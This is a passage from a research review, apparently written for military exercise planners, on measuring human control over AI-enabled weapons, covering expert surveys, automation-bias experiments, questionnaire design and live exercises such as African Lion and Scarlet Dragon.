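The second row shows that half the participants found the less accurate weapon more acceptable, which suggests they cared about more than errors. They argued that machine learning makes it harder for users to understand a weapon and anticipate what it will do. The other half thought strict limits on time and area could compensate for this.

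Bruun's most useful finding for exercise design is that many participants would accept one of the three sources of unpredictability in the scenarios if the other two were predictable, but most considered a scenario with more than one problematic, if not impermissible. The three sources were a target whose status could change, a system whose behaviour was hard to foresee, and an environment in which civilians might appear. The pick-up truck scenario had all three. A truck is a lawful target only while fighters are using it for military purposes, the software had learned to recognise it from examples, and the target area was centred on a highway that civilians normally used.

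Exercise staff could use this pattern by starting with one unpredictable condition and adding another partway through. For example, a captain switches to veto mode when the sea around the ship is empty, a ferry enters the area twenty minutes later, and staff see whether anyone reconsiders the setting. But the "more than one" rule comes from the opinions of a small group, and a ferry full of passengers may matter more than two minor uncertainties about the software.

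Participants also disagreed about overrides. Many thought control included being able to supervise a weapon and cancel its attack until the last minute. Others called this desirable but said the law did not require it, as long as users could still exercise judgement about the situation. Participants broadly agreed that users must be able to reasonably anticipate and control a weapon's behaviour and effects, which is how Bruun defines human agency.

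Most participants were specialists in the law of war. Bruun notes that they often mentioned ethical concerns but rarely explained them, and that discussing limits on a weapon can make it seem acceptable to people who would rather ban it. The scenarios also cannot provide evidence about how well overrides work, because their main use cases ruled out intervention after launch.

### What experts mean by control

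In a study published in 2025, researchers in the Netherlands and Australia let experts come up with their own categories, whereas UNIDIR and SIPRI gave participants a set to choose from. The researchers interviewed twelve people for about two hours each: four specialists in human factors, four in engineering and AI, three philosophers and only one person from the military.

The researchers used the repertory grid technique, a method from psychology for finding out which distinctions a person uses to make sense of a subject. An interviewer presents three examples and asks which two are alike and how they differ from the third. Given a car, a remotely piloted Reaper drone and a loitering munition that cannot receive commands after launch, an expert might say that people control the first two continuously but the munition only before launch. This gives a scale from "continuous" to "prior" control.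 The expert rates every system in the study on this scale from 1 to 5, and the interviewer then presents another set of three.

The study covered eight systems: the three in this example, a small drone that hunts people by facial recognition, a robot that follows written instructions, a robot teammate, a computer virus modelled on Stuxnet and an AI agent that spreads disinformation. The twelve experts produced 156 scales in total. The researchers sorted 111 of these into 17 shared themes. Autonomy, destructiveness, the timing of control and physical form came up most often. Another 26 scales were unique to one person, and the researchers set the rest aside because their meaning was unclear.

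The experts had little vocabulary in common, and no theme came up in all twelve interviews. For each pair of experts, the researchers divided the number of themes both had used by the number that either had used. The average was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about the score two experts would get if they each used ten themes and shared three. It's unclear whether 0.18 is unusually low, because the researchers knew of no similar study that had used this measure, and their own decisions about which scales belonged together affected the result.

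The experts also applied some of their shared themes differently. Their ratings varied most for team membership, trust, moral sensitivity and training. Officers asked to rate their "trust" in a system may therefore rate different things. The study had one military participant, so it can't show whether serving officers would disagree as much as this mostly academic group did. Exercise staff still have good reason to try out their questions on a few operators first and ask what they understood by each word.

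AutoPractices, a European research project that Bode led, also asked open-ended questions. According to Nadibaidze's *Map of Practices* (2025), the team conducted a survey of eight optional questions and a set of one-on-one interviews between October 2024 and March 2025. It then held an online workshop in May and an in-person workshop in June to discuss a draft summary of the answers. By July 2025, 47 people had taken part, including current and former military personnel, lawyers, engineers and members of civil society groups. The project's final toolkit, *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), gives a total of 49.

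The survey defined human agency as the capacity to understand and foresee what a system will do, decide on suitable action in time, and act in a way that can affect how the system is used. Besides the cross-checking that Bode recommends, respondents wanted people to be able to slow a system down or switch it off if necessary. The summary warns against reducing human decisions to "a veto or nominal approval". One respondent recommended "tactical patience", but another made an exception for defence against fast-moving threats.

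The project shows which practices experts consider important, but Nadibaidze groups the answers into eight themes without counting how many people supported each practice. The team also chose not to publish a breakdown by profession, because participants might have described themselves differently, so readers can't compare operators with lawyers. The questionnaire supplied the definition of agency, so the answers can't show whether experts would have defined it the same way. Exercise staff can still use the definition by turning its parts into questions about a specific event.

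### How far officers trust AI

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, an officer who teaches at the US Army War College, asked senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges to imagine that US Army forces were using a new AI-enabled technology in a large war. Each officer read nine versions of the scenario and rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5. The versions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the rules governing it, and the number of casualties. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature affects the rating.

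Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.59 for technology with moderate precision, 0.62 with substantial precision and 0.70 with maximum precision. Trust averaged 0.68 for technology that collected intelligence and 0.66 for technology that protected forces, both higher than for strikes. Officers also had more trust in systems that were not fully autonomous and in those subject to international regulation. These effects are fairly small. On the original five-point scale, going from moderate to maximum precision raised average trust from about 3.4 to 3.8.

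*Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's summary for a military audience, published by the Modern War Institute, gives the sample as nearly 100 officers and over 800 ratings, and it is not representative of the US military. A second survey, in November 2023, covered nearly 500 cadets training to become officers. They were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission. Rank and age may therefore affect how people rate a system, but the two groups differ in too many ways for the surveys to separate the effects of rank from those of age or experience.

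Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. The officers seem to have considered more than reliability. One said their rating depended on the ratio of civilian deaths to American soldiers saved, and others cared about compliance with international law. A system can work as expected and still kill more people than an officer is prepared to accept. Staff who want to know whether an operator expected the machine to be right should ask that directly, without using the word "trust".

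Trust is also different from approval. Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may approve systems they don't trust. An operator might accept a recommendation because she believes it, because her commander expects her to, or because refusing would take too long. A record of her approval doesn't show which reason applied, so a questionnaire should ask about trust and approval separately.

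### From preferences to events

The UNIDIR and SIPRI exercises mainly collected preferences, the repertory grid study collected concepts, and Lushenko's surveys measured expectations about hypothetical systems. None of the participants had to stop a real or simulated system before a deadline. UNIDIR participants who chose veto mode assumed that the operator could intervene if necessary. But veto mode includes cases where the stop command takes effect nine seconds after launch, as well as cases where the operator has six seconds to spare.

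Preferences are still useful, because the people who will command a system are well placed to help define the appropriate level of control before an exercise. Staff can also turn a preference into a prediction. If a captain says that veto mode is suitable for defending the ship against drones, staff can ask how often the operator will stop a wrong launch, record the answer and test it in the exercise.

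Once the exercise is under way, the questions should be about events. A typical item is "I had meaningful control over the system during the exercise." An operator who had control for 58 minutes but lost it during the two that mattered could reasonably agree, and she may have her own idea of what "meaningful" means. If she disagrees, the staff won't know whether she lacked information, time or authority.

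A better questionnaire item covers one event and one step in the override chain, and explains what the numbers mean. It should mention what the system did without revealing whether the system was right. Staff should ask the same questions after correct recommendations, or participants will soon work out that the questionnaire only appears after a planted error.

Respondents also need a way to say that a question doesn't apply. An operator who never doubted a target can only guess whether she would have had time to stop the attack. If she has to choose a number, her guess will look like evidence of a blocked override, when the real problem may have been automation bias. Participants using SIPRI's form had a similar option, which was to say that they needed more information.

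These three items ask about a simulated launch against "track 7", an object that the ship's sensors are following:

| Item | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the system picked track 7 at 14:32, how well could you judge whether it was right? | I had only the system's recommendation | I had other evidence but couldn't check it | I could check it against another source |
| When you first doubted the choice of track 7, how much time was left to stop the launch? | None | Enough to stop it, but not to check first | Enough to check and then stop it |
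| Did the operator need anyone's permission to stop the launch at track 7? | I'm certain she did | I wasn't sure | I'm certain she didn't |

Respondents can choose 2 or 4 for an answer in between. Every item should also offer "I did not notice this event", and the second item should add "I never doubted it". The first two items are for the operator and follow the first two parts of the AutoPractices definition, understanding a system and deciding in time. The third covers authority, and staff should ask both the operator and the commander this item in the same words.

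The second item is useful for finding out what the operator thought she could do. An operator who believes it's too late may not press stop even when five seconds remain. People under pressure judge time unreliably, so her rating is a poor measure of the time she had, but comparing it with the system's log would reveal the mistake.

Staff should collect the ratings soon after the event and before anyone discusses it. An operator who already knows that the interceptor hit a friendly aircraft may remember having more doubts than she did. Interrupting a fifteen-second engagement with a form would change what the form is meant to measure, but the next lull is usually early enough. Researchers have surveyed soldiers straight after force-on-force exercises, so the method is practical in the field.

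### Ratings before and after an autonomy shift

A rating taken only after an autonomy shift doesn't show what the shift changed. Suppose two operators each give a 2 for the time they had to stop a launch in veto mode. Earlier, in approval mode, the first had given a 4 for a similar event and the second a 2. The first operator seems to have become less able to intervene after the shift. The second was already struggling, perhaps because her display was hard to read, and returning to approval mode would probably not help her much.

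Asking operators beforehand how well they expect to manage in the other mode is also useful. An operator who predicts a 4 for veto mode but later reports a 2 was overconfident. Her commander may have relied on the same belief when ordering the shift.

Some of the difference between two ratings will be noise. Lushenko showed respondents the same scenario before and after the nine others, and their two answers agreed only 87% of the time, even though they had nothing to react to except the questions in between. In an exercise, tiredness, practice and the memory of earlier mistakes can also affect ratings. If possible, some crews should therefore go through the same events without the change of mode. If their ratings fall by just as much, the change of mode is probably not the cause. Wargames that assign crews to conditions at random can separate these influences more reliably.

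Questioning operators during an exercise can change how they perform. If staff ask an operator just after the system changes mode what it will do if she stays silent, they remind her of the change, and she may then perform better than she would on a real ship. One way to test for this is to ask half of the crews at that point and the rest at the end, then compare how many of the planted errors each group noticed.

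### Rank, role and small samples

People in a military unit have good reasons to give the answer their commander wants. Lushenko notes that the culture leaders set shapes how subordinates behave, including whether they adopt AI. An operator who says she lacked the authority to stop a launch may seem to be criticising the captain. Participants should therefore answer individually, before the group debriefing, and hand their forms to someone outside the chain of command. Researchers took similar precautions with experts. SIPRI held its discussions under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids attributing remarks to individuals, and AutoPractices separated survey answers from names.

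Answers in a small exercise are hard to keep anonymous if they are recorded by role. Staff need to know each person's role to compare operators with commanders, but a ship has only one captain, so everyone will know which answers are the captain's. In that case, staff should not promise anonymity. They can promise that the answers won't affect anyone's performance review, if the organisation is willing to keep that promise.

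The staff should word shared questions identically for people in every role. Otherwise they will repeat UNIDIR's problem and mistake a difference between questions for a disagreement between people. Some questions apply to only one role. For example, a commander can say what she intended when she ordered an autonomy shift, but she may not know what was on the operator's screen.

Most exercises involve too few people for averages to mean much. If six operators rate the time they had as 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5, the average is 3, a rating that none of them gave. It's better to list all the ratings and find out what the two groups did differently. Staff should also count people separately from answers, so that five operators who each rate twenty events are recorded as five people and 100 answers. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, and Lushenko allowed for this when he analyzed 800 ratings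 from about 100 officers.

A small exercise in which no override fails is weak evidence that overrides are reliable. Suppose one in five trained operators would be unable to stop a certain kind of wrong launch. An exercise with five randomly chosen operators would include none of them about a third of the time, and one with twelve would include none about 7% of the time. A single well-documented failure is more informative because it proves that an override can fail in this way, though it doesn't show how often.

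### When operators and commanders disagree

A commander might answer the question about permission with a 5, certain that the operator could stop the launch without asking anyone, while the operator answers with a 1. The staff should report this disagreement as the finding rather than average the scores, because an average of 3 would suggest that both were unsure when each was certain of something different.

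The operator's belief about whether she may act alone matters more to the outcome than the commander's. If she thinks she needs permission, she'll call the captain and may run out of time, even if the written orders allowed her to act alone. The staff may still be able to use the orders to decide whether to train an operator who misread a clear order or rewrite an ambiguous one.

Conversely, the operator may believe she can stop any launch, while the captain believes that only the captain can. Her first override might work, but a reprimand could then make her and her colleagues reluctant to override again. An exercise that recorded only successful stops would not reveal this risk.

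Sometimes an operator and a commander disagree and are both right, because they are judging different things. The operator may rate her chance of stopping a launch as low because she had too little time to act at her own screen, while the commander rates it as high because another officer could have cut power to the launcher. The staff should ask each of them to explain their rating before they hear the other's answer, then ask whether the operator knew about the second cut-off and whether the other officer knew that anyone was relying on it.

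## Controlled experiments on when people reject a machine's advice

An operator can feel sure of her judgment about a target even when she has accepted a wrong recommendation. Controlled experiments can reveal such errors because the researchers know the correct answer and randomly assign who receives right or wrong advice. Random assignment also helps identify causes. If participants who are told that a system is well tested follow it more often than those who are told it isn't, the description is probably the reason.

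In most of these experiments, participants change an answer on a screen, which is much easier than stopping a weapon. In a few, they supervise a machine or take over when it fails.

### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025. The public sample came from a 2022 survey in nine countries, and the researchers kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university, to match the cadets.

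Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the first five timed rounds, they could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. The last five were harder, and some hid one of the identifying features completely.

Once a participant had answered, a supposed team member gave advice, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The advice varied at random in three ways:

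- It came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.
- The advice was either right or wrong.

These choices produce eight conditions. In a ninth, the researchers told participants that their team couldn't reach them, and the first answer stood.

Kahn and colleagues then sorted the easier rounds with AI advice into four outcomes. They left out the harder rounds because participants couldn't always check the advice for themselves.

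| | Participant switches to the machine's answer | Participant doesn't switch |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Machine is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

The cadets showed automation bias less than half as often as the public. The paper gives several rates that look comparable but are shares of different things:

| Measure | Cadets | Public | Share of what |
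|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | All easier rounds with AI advice |
| Automation bias, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
| Algorithm aversion | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | All easier rounds with AI advice |
| Any change of answer, summary tables | 14% | 23% | All rounds with advice |
| Any change of answer, main text | 6.5% | 11.6% | Not explained |

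The second row is the most useful for an exercise because it shows how often people followed the machine when it was wrong. The rates in the first row are about half as large because they include rounds in which the machine was right and automation bias was impossible. The adjusted rates account for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Their 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, don't overlap.

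### A problem with the aversion rate

The two groups' aversion rates are almost identical, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' training and experience didn't make them more willing to accept correct advice, which would be a serious weakness. They cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988 after rejecting the ship's correct identification of it.

But the aversion rate probably overstates how often participants rejected correct advice. The machine was right in about half of the rounds, so a rate of 45% of all rounds would mean that participants rejected roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations. It seems more likely that the count includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

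An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a cadet receives correct advice on 100 aircraft. She had already identified 77 correctly, the cadets' average in practice, and she uses the advice to correct 11 of her 23 mistakes. She has rejected correct advice 12 times, but a count of unchanged answers would be 89 because it includes the 77 that were already right. Now suppose a member of the public gets 52 right, the public's average in practice, and corrects 10 of 48 mistakes. This person has rejected correct advice 38 times, but the count of unchanged answers is 90, almost the same as the cadet's. The practice rounds had no time limit, so both groups were probably less accurate in the experiment itself. Still, the cadets may well have been better than the public at accepting correct advice, and the published rate would not show it.

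Exercise staff can avoid this problem by recording each participant's first answer and counting only disagreements with the machine. When there are only two possible answers and the person and machine disagree, exactly one of them is right. Automation bias is the share of cases in which the person was right but switched to the machine's answer, and algorithm aversion is the share in which the machine was right but the person kept their own.

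### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. They randomized the advice but not who attended West Point. The cadets knew more about AI, and 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the public sample. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI tools had become much more common. Only 236 of the 529 invited cadets finished it, for a small amount of course credit, and these volunteers may have been more careful than the rest.

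The adjusted comparison doesn't identify the cause either. Being a cadet significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice, while knowledge of AI, attitudes to it and practice scores did not. The difference between cadets and others could reflect training, selection, motivation or the date of the survey. To find out whether a course reduces automation bias, an army would have to assign some officers to take it and others to wait, then test both groups.

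### How well tested the adviser was

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them. In the public sample, the rates were nearly the same for well-tested and less-tested advisers, at 11.7% and 11.4%. All four figures are from the main text, which uses an unexplained basis that gives lower rates, so they aren't comparable with the 14% and 23% in the summary tables.

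Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as justified confidence. That confidence was reasonable, since testing usually makes a system more reliable. But in this experiment the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random for both kinds of adviser, so the description had no connection with accuracy, and cadets gained nothing by trusting the well-tested adviser more. The result shows that one sentence about testing can nearly double how often trained people change their answers. If a commander tells one crew that the software has passed its trials and says nothing to another, the two crews may override it at different rates for that reason alone, so staff should record what each crew heard.

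### The nine-country forerunner

The public sample came from an earlier and much larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, in which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Overall, participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice.

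People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into an index. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the highest. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

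Participants' confidence in their own ability also affected how often they switched. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. The perfect scorers also distinguished between AI advisers, following the well-tested one in about 20% of rounds and the less-tested one in 16%.

These rates include changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, so the word "bias" in the title can mislead. A person who switches 25% of the time may be using good advice well. Horowitz and Kahn also examined accuracy among people with little confidence in their own ability. When an AI suggested a correction to a wrong answer, accuracy in this group was about 50% for those with the least background in AI and nearly 70% for those with the most.

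The curve compares different people at one point in time, so it doesn't show that a short AI course would first make an officer too trusting. But it's a good reason to check whether one would, particularly if an army plans to give operators a one-hour briefing on the assumption that some knowledge is always better than none.

### Advice that people can't check

People deferred to the machine far more often in an experiment where they could rely only on memory. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

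The researchers ran this twice, with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The robot had told everyone that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference. People changed their minds in 65% of disagreements with a machine that displayed its advice as text, compared with 68% for a talking humanoid.

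These rates are much higher than the 18.2% for the public in the aircraft experiment, partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements. Another likely reason is that their participants had nothing to check the advice against, whereas those in the easier aircraft rounds could look at the plane and the guide. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this. But if that explanation is right, an operator whose only evidence is a marker on a screen will judge that marker poorly, regardless of training.

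Participants' confidence also rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale when the robot agreed with them, even though its agreement was random. If a machine happens to repeat an operator's mistake, the operator may become harder to correct. Staff who study only disagreements will miss such cases, so they should ask the operator how confident she was before and after the advice.

Holbrook and colleagues say their task doesn't resemble real target identification. But participants seemed to take it seriously, since they were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

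### Advice about values

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) examined a decision with no correct answer. It studied 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months in a command-and-control simulation, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. Each cadet then chose one of five options in an imaginary war, ranging from one where all the civilians would survive and all the soldiers would die (6 million deaths) to one where all the soldiers would survive and the civilians would die (4 million deaths).

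The assistant then recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The robot and human assistants had almost the same influence, at 49% and 48%. When the same assistant next recommended the option with the fewest civilian deaths, 28 of those 30 cadets changed again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

No cadets answered a second time without advice, so some might have changed their minds simply because the researchers asked again. Their written explanations mentioned outcomes, duties to protect people, personal values and trust in the assistant, which suggests that at least some were weighing reasons. Even so, a commander whose choice between soldiers and civilians depends on the latest recommendation hasn't kept much control over the aims of an operation. The agency-preservation test in which staff record a participant's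 judgement before showing the machine's advice would detect this dependence. It would work equally well with a human adviser.

### A wargame with 48 teams

People usually set the rules for a weapon in groups, rather than alone at a screen. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues ran a wargame with 214 people from government, the military, intelligence agencies and universities, in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a crisis near Taiwan, in which many small Chinese militia vessels confronted an American carrier group.

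In the first part, teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy (high or low) and its crew's training (good or poor). In the second part's scenario, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's recommendation, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the militia. Teams then had to respond to China, which either escalated or tried to preserve the status quo.

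China's behaviour had a statistically significant effect on the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. This is surprising because officers' trust rose with a technology's precision in Lushenko's survey. People may say they trust a precise weapon more and still choose the same rules for it, especially if their main worry is starting a war.

However, the sample was too small to rule out a substantial effect. If the teams were evenly divided, 24 had the accurate weapon and 24 the inaccurate one. Even if 18 of the first group (75%) and 12 of the second (50%) had authorised its use, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. The result therefore doesn't show that accuracy and training are irrelevant. The game also tested only prior control, since the teams never had the chance to stop the weapon.

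### Supervising a machine that makes decisions

In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021), Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO compared three ways of dividing work between a person and a machine. Seven health professionals in a simulated pandemic hospital had to decide which patients would get intensive care, an ordinary bed or treatment at home. There weren't enough beds, and patients got worse while they waited.

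In the first design, the software gave advice and the participant made every decision. The researchers had built the advice from the answers of ten people with no medical expertise. Participants said they felt in control, but many also said they took a disagreement with the advice as a sign that they should change their decision, and one explained that "all those other doctors probably know best".

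The second design let the software handle routine patients and pass the difficult ones to the professional, who could overrule this division. Participants valued being able to overrule it, but most struggled to keep track of all the patients. The software could also limit their options by filling the last intensive-care bed. Software on a ship could similarly use up interceptors on routine targets, leaving the operator free to decide about the difficult ones but with fewer interceptors to use against them.

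In the third design, the software made every decision using values that the participant had set in a questionnaire, and the participant could only watch. All participants found this uncomfortable and stressed that they couldn't overrule the software. They also felt less responsible for the outcome. One said that reading a single explanation meant missing the decisions about three other patients.

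The study had only seven participants, so it can't provide reliable estimates of these effects. They all tried the designs in the same order, so tiredness or familiarity may explain some of the differences. Van der Waa and colleagues propose measuring control in three ways: whether people feel they have it, whether the team follows ethical rules, and whether its behaviour matches their values. The study's most useful finding is that people felt in control in the first design even as they deferred to poor advice, which shows why the feeling alone isn't enough.

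TNO has since applied these ideas to military teams. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, warn against giving someone a decision without the time or information to make it. Their example is a self-driving car that suddenly returns control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver then gets the blame for a crash that the car's design made almost impossible to avoid.

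### Taking over when automation fails

The experiments most similar to overriding a machine measure how quickly people step in after it fails. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) used a simulated air traffic control task in which software helped participants detect aircraft on conflicting paths. When the software failed to resolve a conflict, participants had to resolve it themselves, and those with a lower degree of automation did so faster.

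This matters for the patrol ship example, where the operator needs 24 seconds in either mode. If she does less of the work in veto mode, she may need longer to notice and understand a problem. Switching to veto mode would then reduce her slack both by moving the deadline forward and by slowing her down. If she needed 28 seconds, her slack would be minus 13 seconds rather than minus 9. The four extra seconds are hypothetical. Griffiths and colleagues compared degrees of automation and did not change the mode halfway through a task, so an exercise would have to measure the real delay.

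*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) describes the out-of-the-loop performance problem, in which operators who become passive supervisors of reliable systems get worse at predicting what the system will do and at taking in new information. When the system fails, they may not understand why or know what to do.

People can lose track of a situation even while the automation is working well. Jessica Marquez and Mary Cummings, who studied how people supervise automated vehicles, compared operators who chose a route themselves with operators who used one proposed by software. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (2022) reports that the software improved task performance, but the operators who used it knew less about what was going on. If an exercise scored only mission performance, the software would look like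 a success, and the loss of awareness would show only when someone had to intervene.

### Choosing drones with an imperfect adviser

A group at the University of Western Australia, with advice from Australia's defence science agency, has studied a task closer to military planning. Participants pick the better of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could spot the vehicle. Software recommends one as Plan A, and participants can accept it or choose Plan B.

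In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested whether people make better choices when they can see more of the software's reasoning. In the first of two experiments, 73 students each completed 150 missions, and the software's recommendation was wrong in 20% of them. The fuller display showed how the software had scored each vehicle, so an attentive participant could find the error. This display made decisions faster but not more accurate. Letting participants choose when to see it didn't help either, and they asked for it on only 41% of missions.

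When Tatasciore and colleagues combined their studies of this task, the fuller display did improve accuracy. An earlier experiment with 131 students, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), also found a benefit, but telling participants the software's confidence level made no difference. Other studies, however, have found that more information about a machine's reasoning can make people agree with it more often, including when it's wrong. Exercise staff therefore shouldn't assume that operators who can see an explanation have used it to check the recommendation.

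In Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues' *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), participants seemed to examine the information more closely when the software gave no recommendation, but they decided more slowly and less accurately. The extra scrutiny helps preserve human agency, though a commander with little time might reasonably prefer the faster, more accurate decisions made with a recommendation.

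Exercise staff could copy the drone task's use of inconsequential errors. In 10% of the missions where the software's recommendation was correct, its reasoning contained a mistake too small to change the result. Participants therefore couldn't simply reject Plan A whenever they spotted an error, but had to work out whether it mattered, as an operator must before stopping a launch.

### From changing an answer to stopping a weapon

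The aircraft experiment tests a small part of the override chain. The researchers stopped the task, reminded participants of their first answer and asked for a final one. Participants did not have to notice a problem on their own, get permission or send a command over an unreliable link. Everyone had to give a final answer, so silence could not count as approval or a veto. Kahn and colleagues point out that they could not measure failures to act when the machine gives no warning, which are especially dangerous in veto mode.

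The machine was also wrong much more often than an army would tolerate. About half of its advice in the aircraft experiment was wrong, whereas operators of a good system might see one error in a hundred recommendations. They would have fewer chances to make a mistake but also less reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. These experiments may therefore understate how often people would accept wrong advice from a reliable system, even if they would make fewer errors in total.

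Other differences could make the rates too high. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that nine of the studies it covered reported automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. The four that did not report bias all used specialists doing a task that fitted their work, and similar studies that did report it found much weaker evidence. Trained operators may therefore do better on their own equipment than students and online volunteers on a made-up task. But operators might also be tired after a night watch, whereas the West Point survey typically took only 12 minutes.

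The experiments also leave out rank. The adviser in the aircraft experiment was a team member whom participants could ignore freely, while a recommendation at a headquarters may already have the commander's support, so rejecting it can feel like disobedience. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025), a brain-imaging study, compared officer cadets with civilians and found that the cadets had a weaker sense of agency when they disobeyed an order, even to help someone. The researchers inferred this from an indirect measure, and disobeying an order isn't the same as rejecting software's advice. Still, the cadets who resisted wrong advice at West Point might have found that harder if a colonel had passed the advice on.

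An exercise can include the rank, fatigue and real equipment that controlled experiments leave out, but it will produce far fewer observations. The 236 cadets made only 20 automation-bias errors in the easier rounds. If 12 operators each saw five wrong recommendations and followed them at the cadets' adjusted rate of 8.3%, staff would expect about five errors in total, which is too few to tell whether one display or mode is safer than another.

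## Observations from live exercises and system trials

Since 2020, US and British forces have tried out AI with serving and former military staff, in settings from a planning room to a live artillery range. The published results are mostly about speed, such as how quickly a team chose a target or how many plans it produced in an hour. They don't include how often anyone stopped, changed or refused what the machine recommended. No published exercise appears to have measured how well people could override a system before and after its level of autonomy changed. Armed forces may hold unpublished results, so this gap isn't evidence that overrides fail.

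### African Lion 2026

In 2026, 30 partner nations took part in African Lion, the largest US-led military exercise in Africa. In one drill, staff at an operations centre in Agadir, Morocco, used software from the US company Palantir to speed up a decision about an artillery target. Lt. Col. Ramon Leonguerrero said the decision took three minutes and "might have taken two or three hours" five years earlier. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) reports that a person approved the target and ordered the strike.

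If Leonguerrero's estimate is right, the decision was 40 to 60 times faster. But he was comparing one drill with his idea of how long such a decision used to take, and the figure doesn't show how the three minutes were divided. If the staff had spent 2 minutes and 50 seconds preparing the request, the person approving it would have had 10 seconds to find a mistake. If the request had reached her after 30 seconds, she would have had two and a half minutes, which might be enough to check another source.

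We can learn even less about refusal from the drill. CBS News mentions no rejected target, which could mean that every recommendation was sound, that nobody spotted a bad one, or that no reporter saw the refusals. It's also unclear whether the artillery unit could still have called off the strike after receiving the order. To learn anything about override, the staff would have needed to include at least one target that the approver should refuse.

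The approver's sources of information matter too. Much of the operation ran on Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for analysing battlefield data and helping commanders choose targets. Military and industry sources told CBS News that Maven's interface relied on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, so that staff could query the data in plain English. An officer who doubted a recommendation could use this to check the target quickly, but an answer drawn from the same data might repeat the same mistake. Exercise staff could plant an error in the shared data and see whether anyone consults a source outside the system.

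The Army also tested a robot vehicle that navigates the desert on its own while a person fires its machine gun remotely. A representative of the manufacturer said it would be technically possible for the machine to decide when to fire. If the Army ever makes that change, it will need a baseline for how well human gun operators could hold fire, which an exercise like this one could have provided.

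### Maven and the 18th Airborne Corps

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise and now takes place three times a year, according to the U.S. Army's *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*. Participants practise the whole sequence from finding possible targets to firing at them, including filtering out targets they may not lawfully attack. They start with simple simulations and finish by firing live rounds at practice targets.

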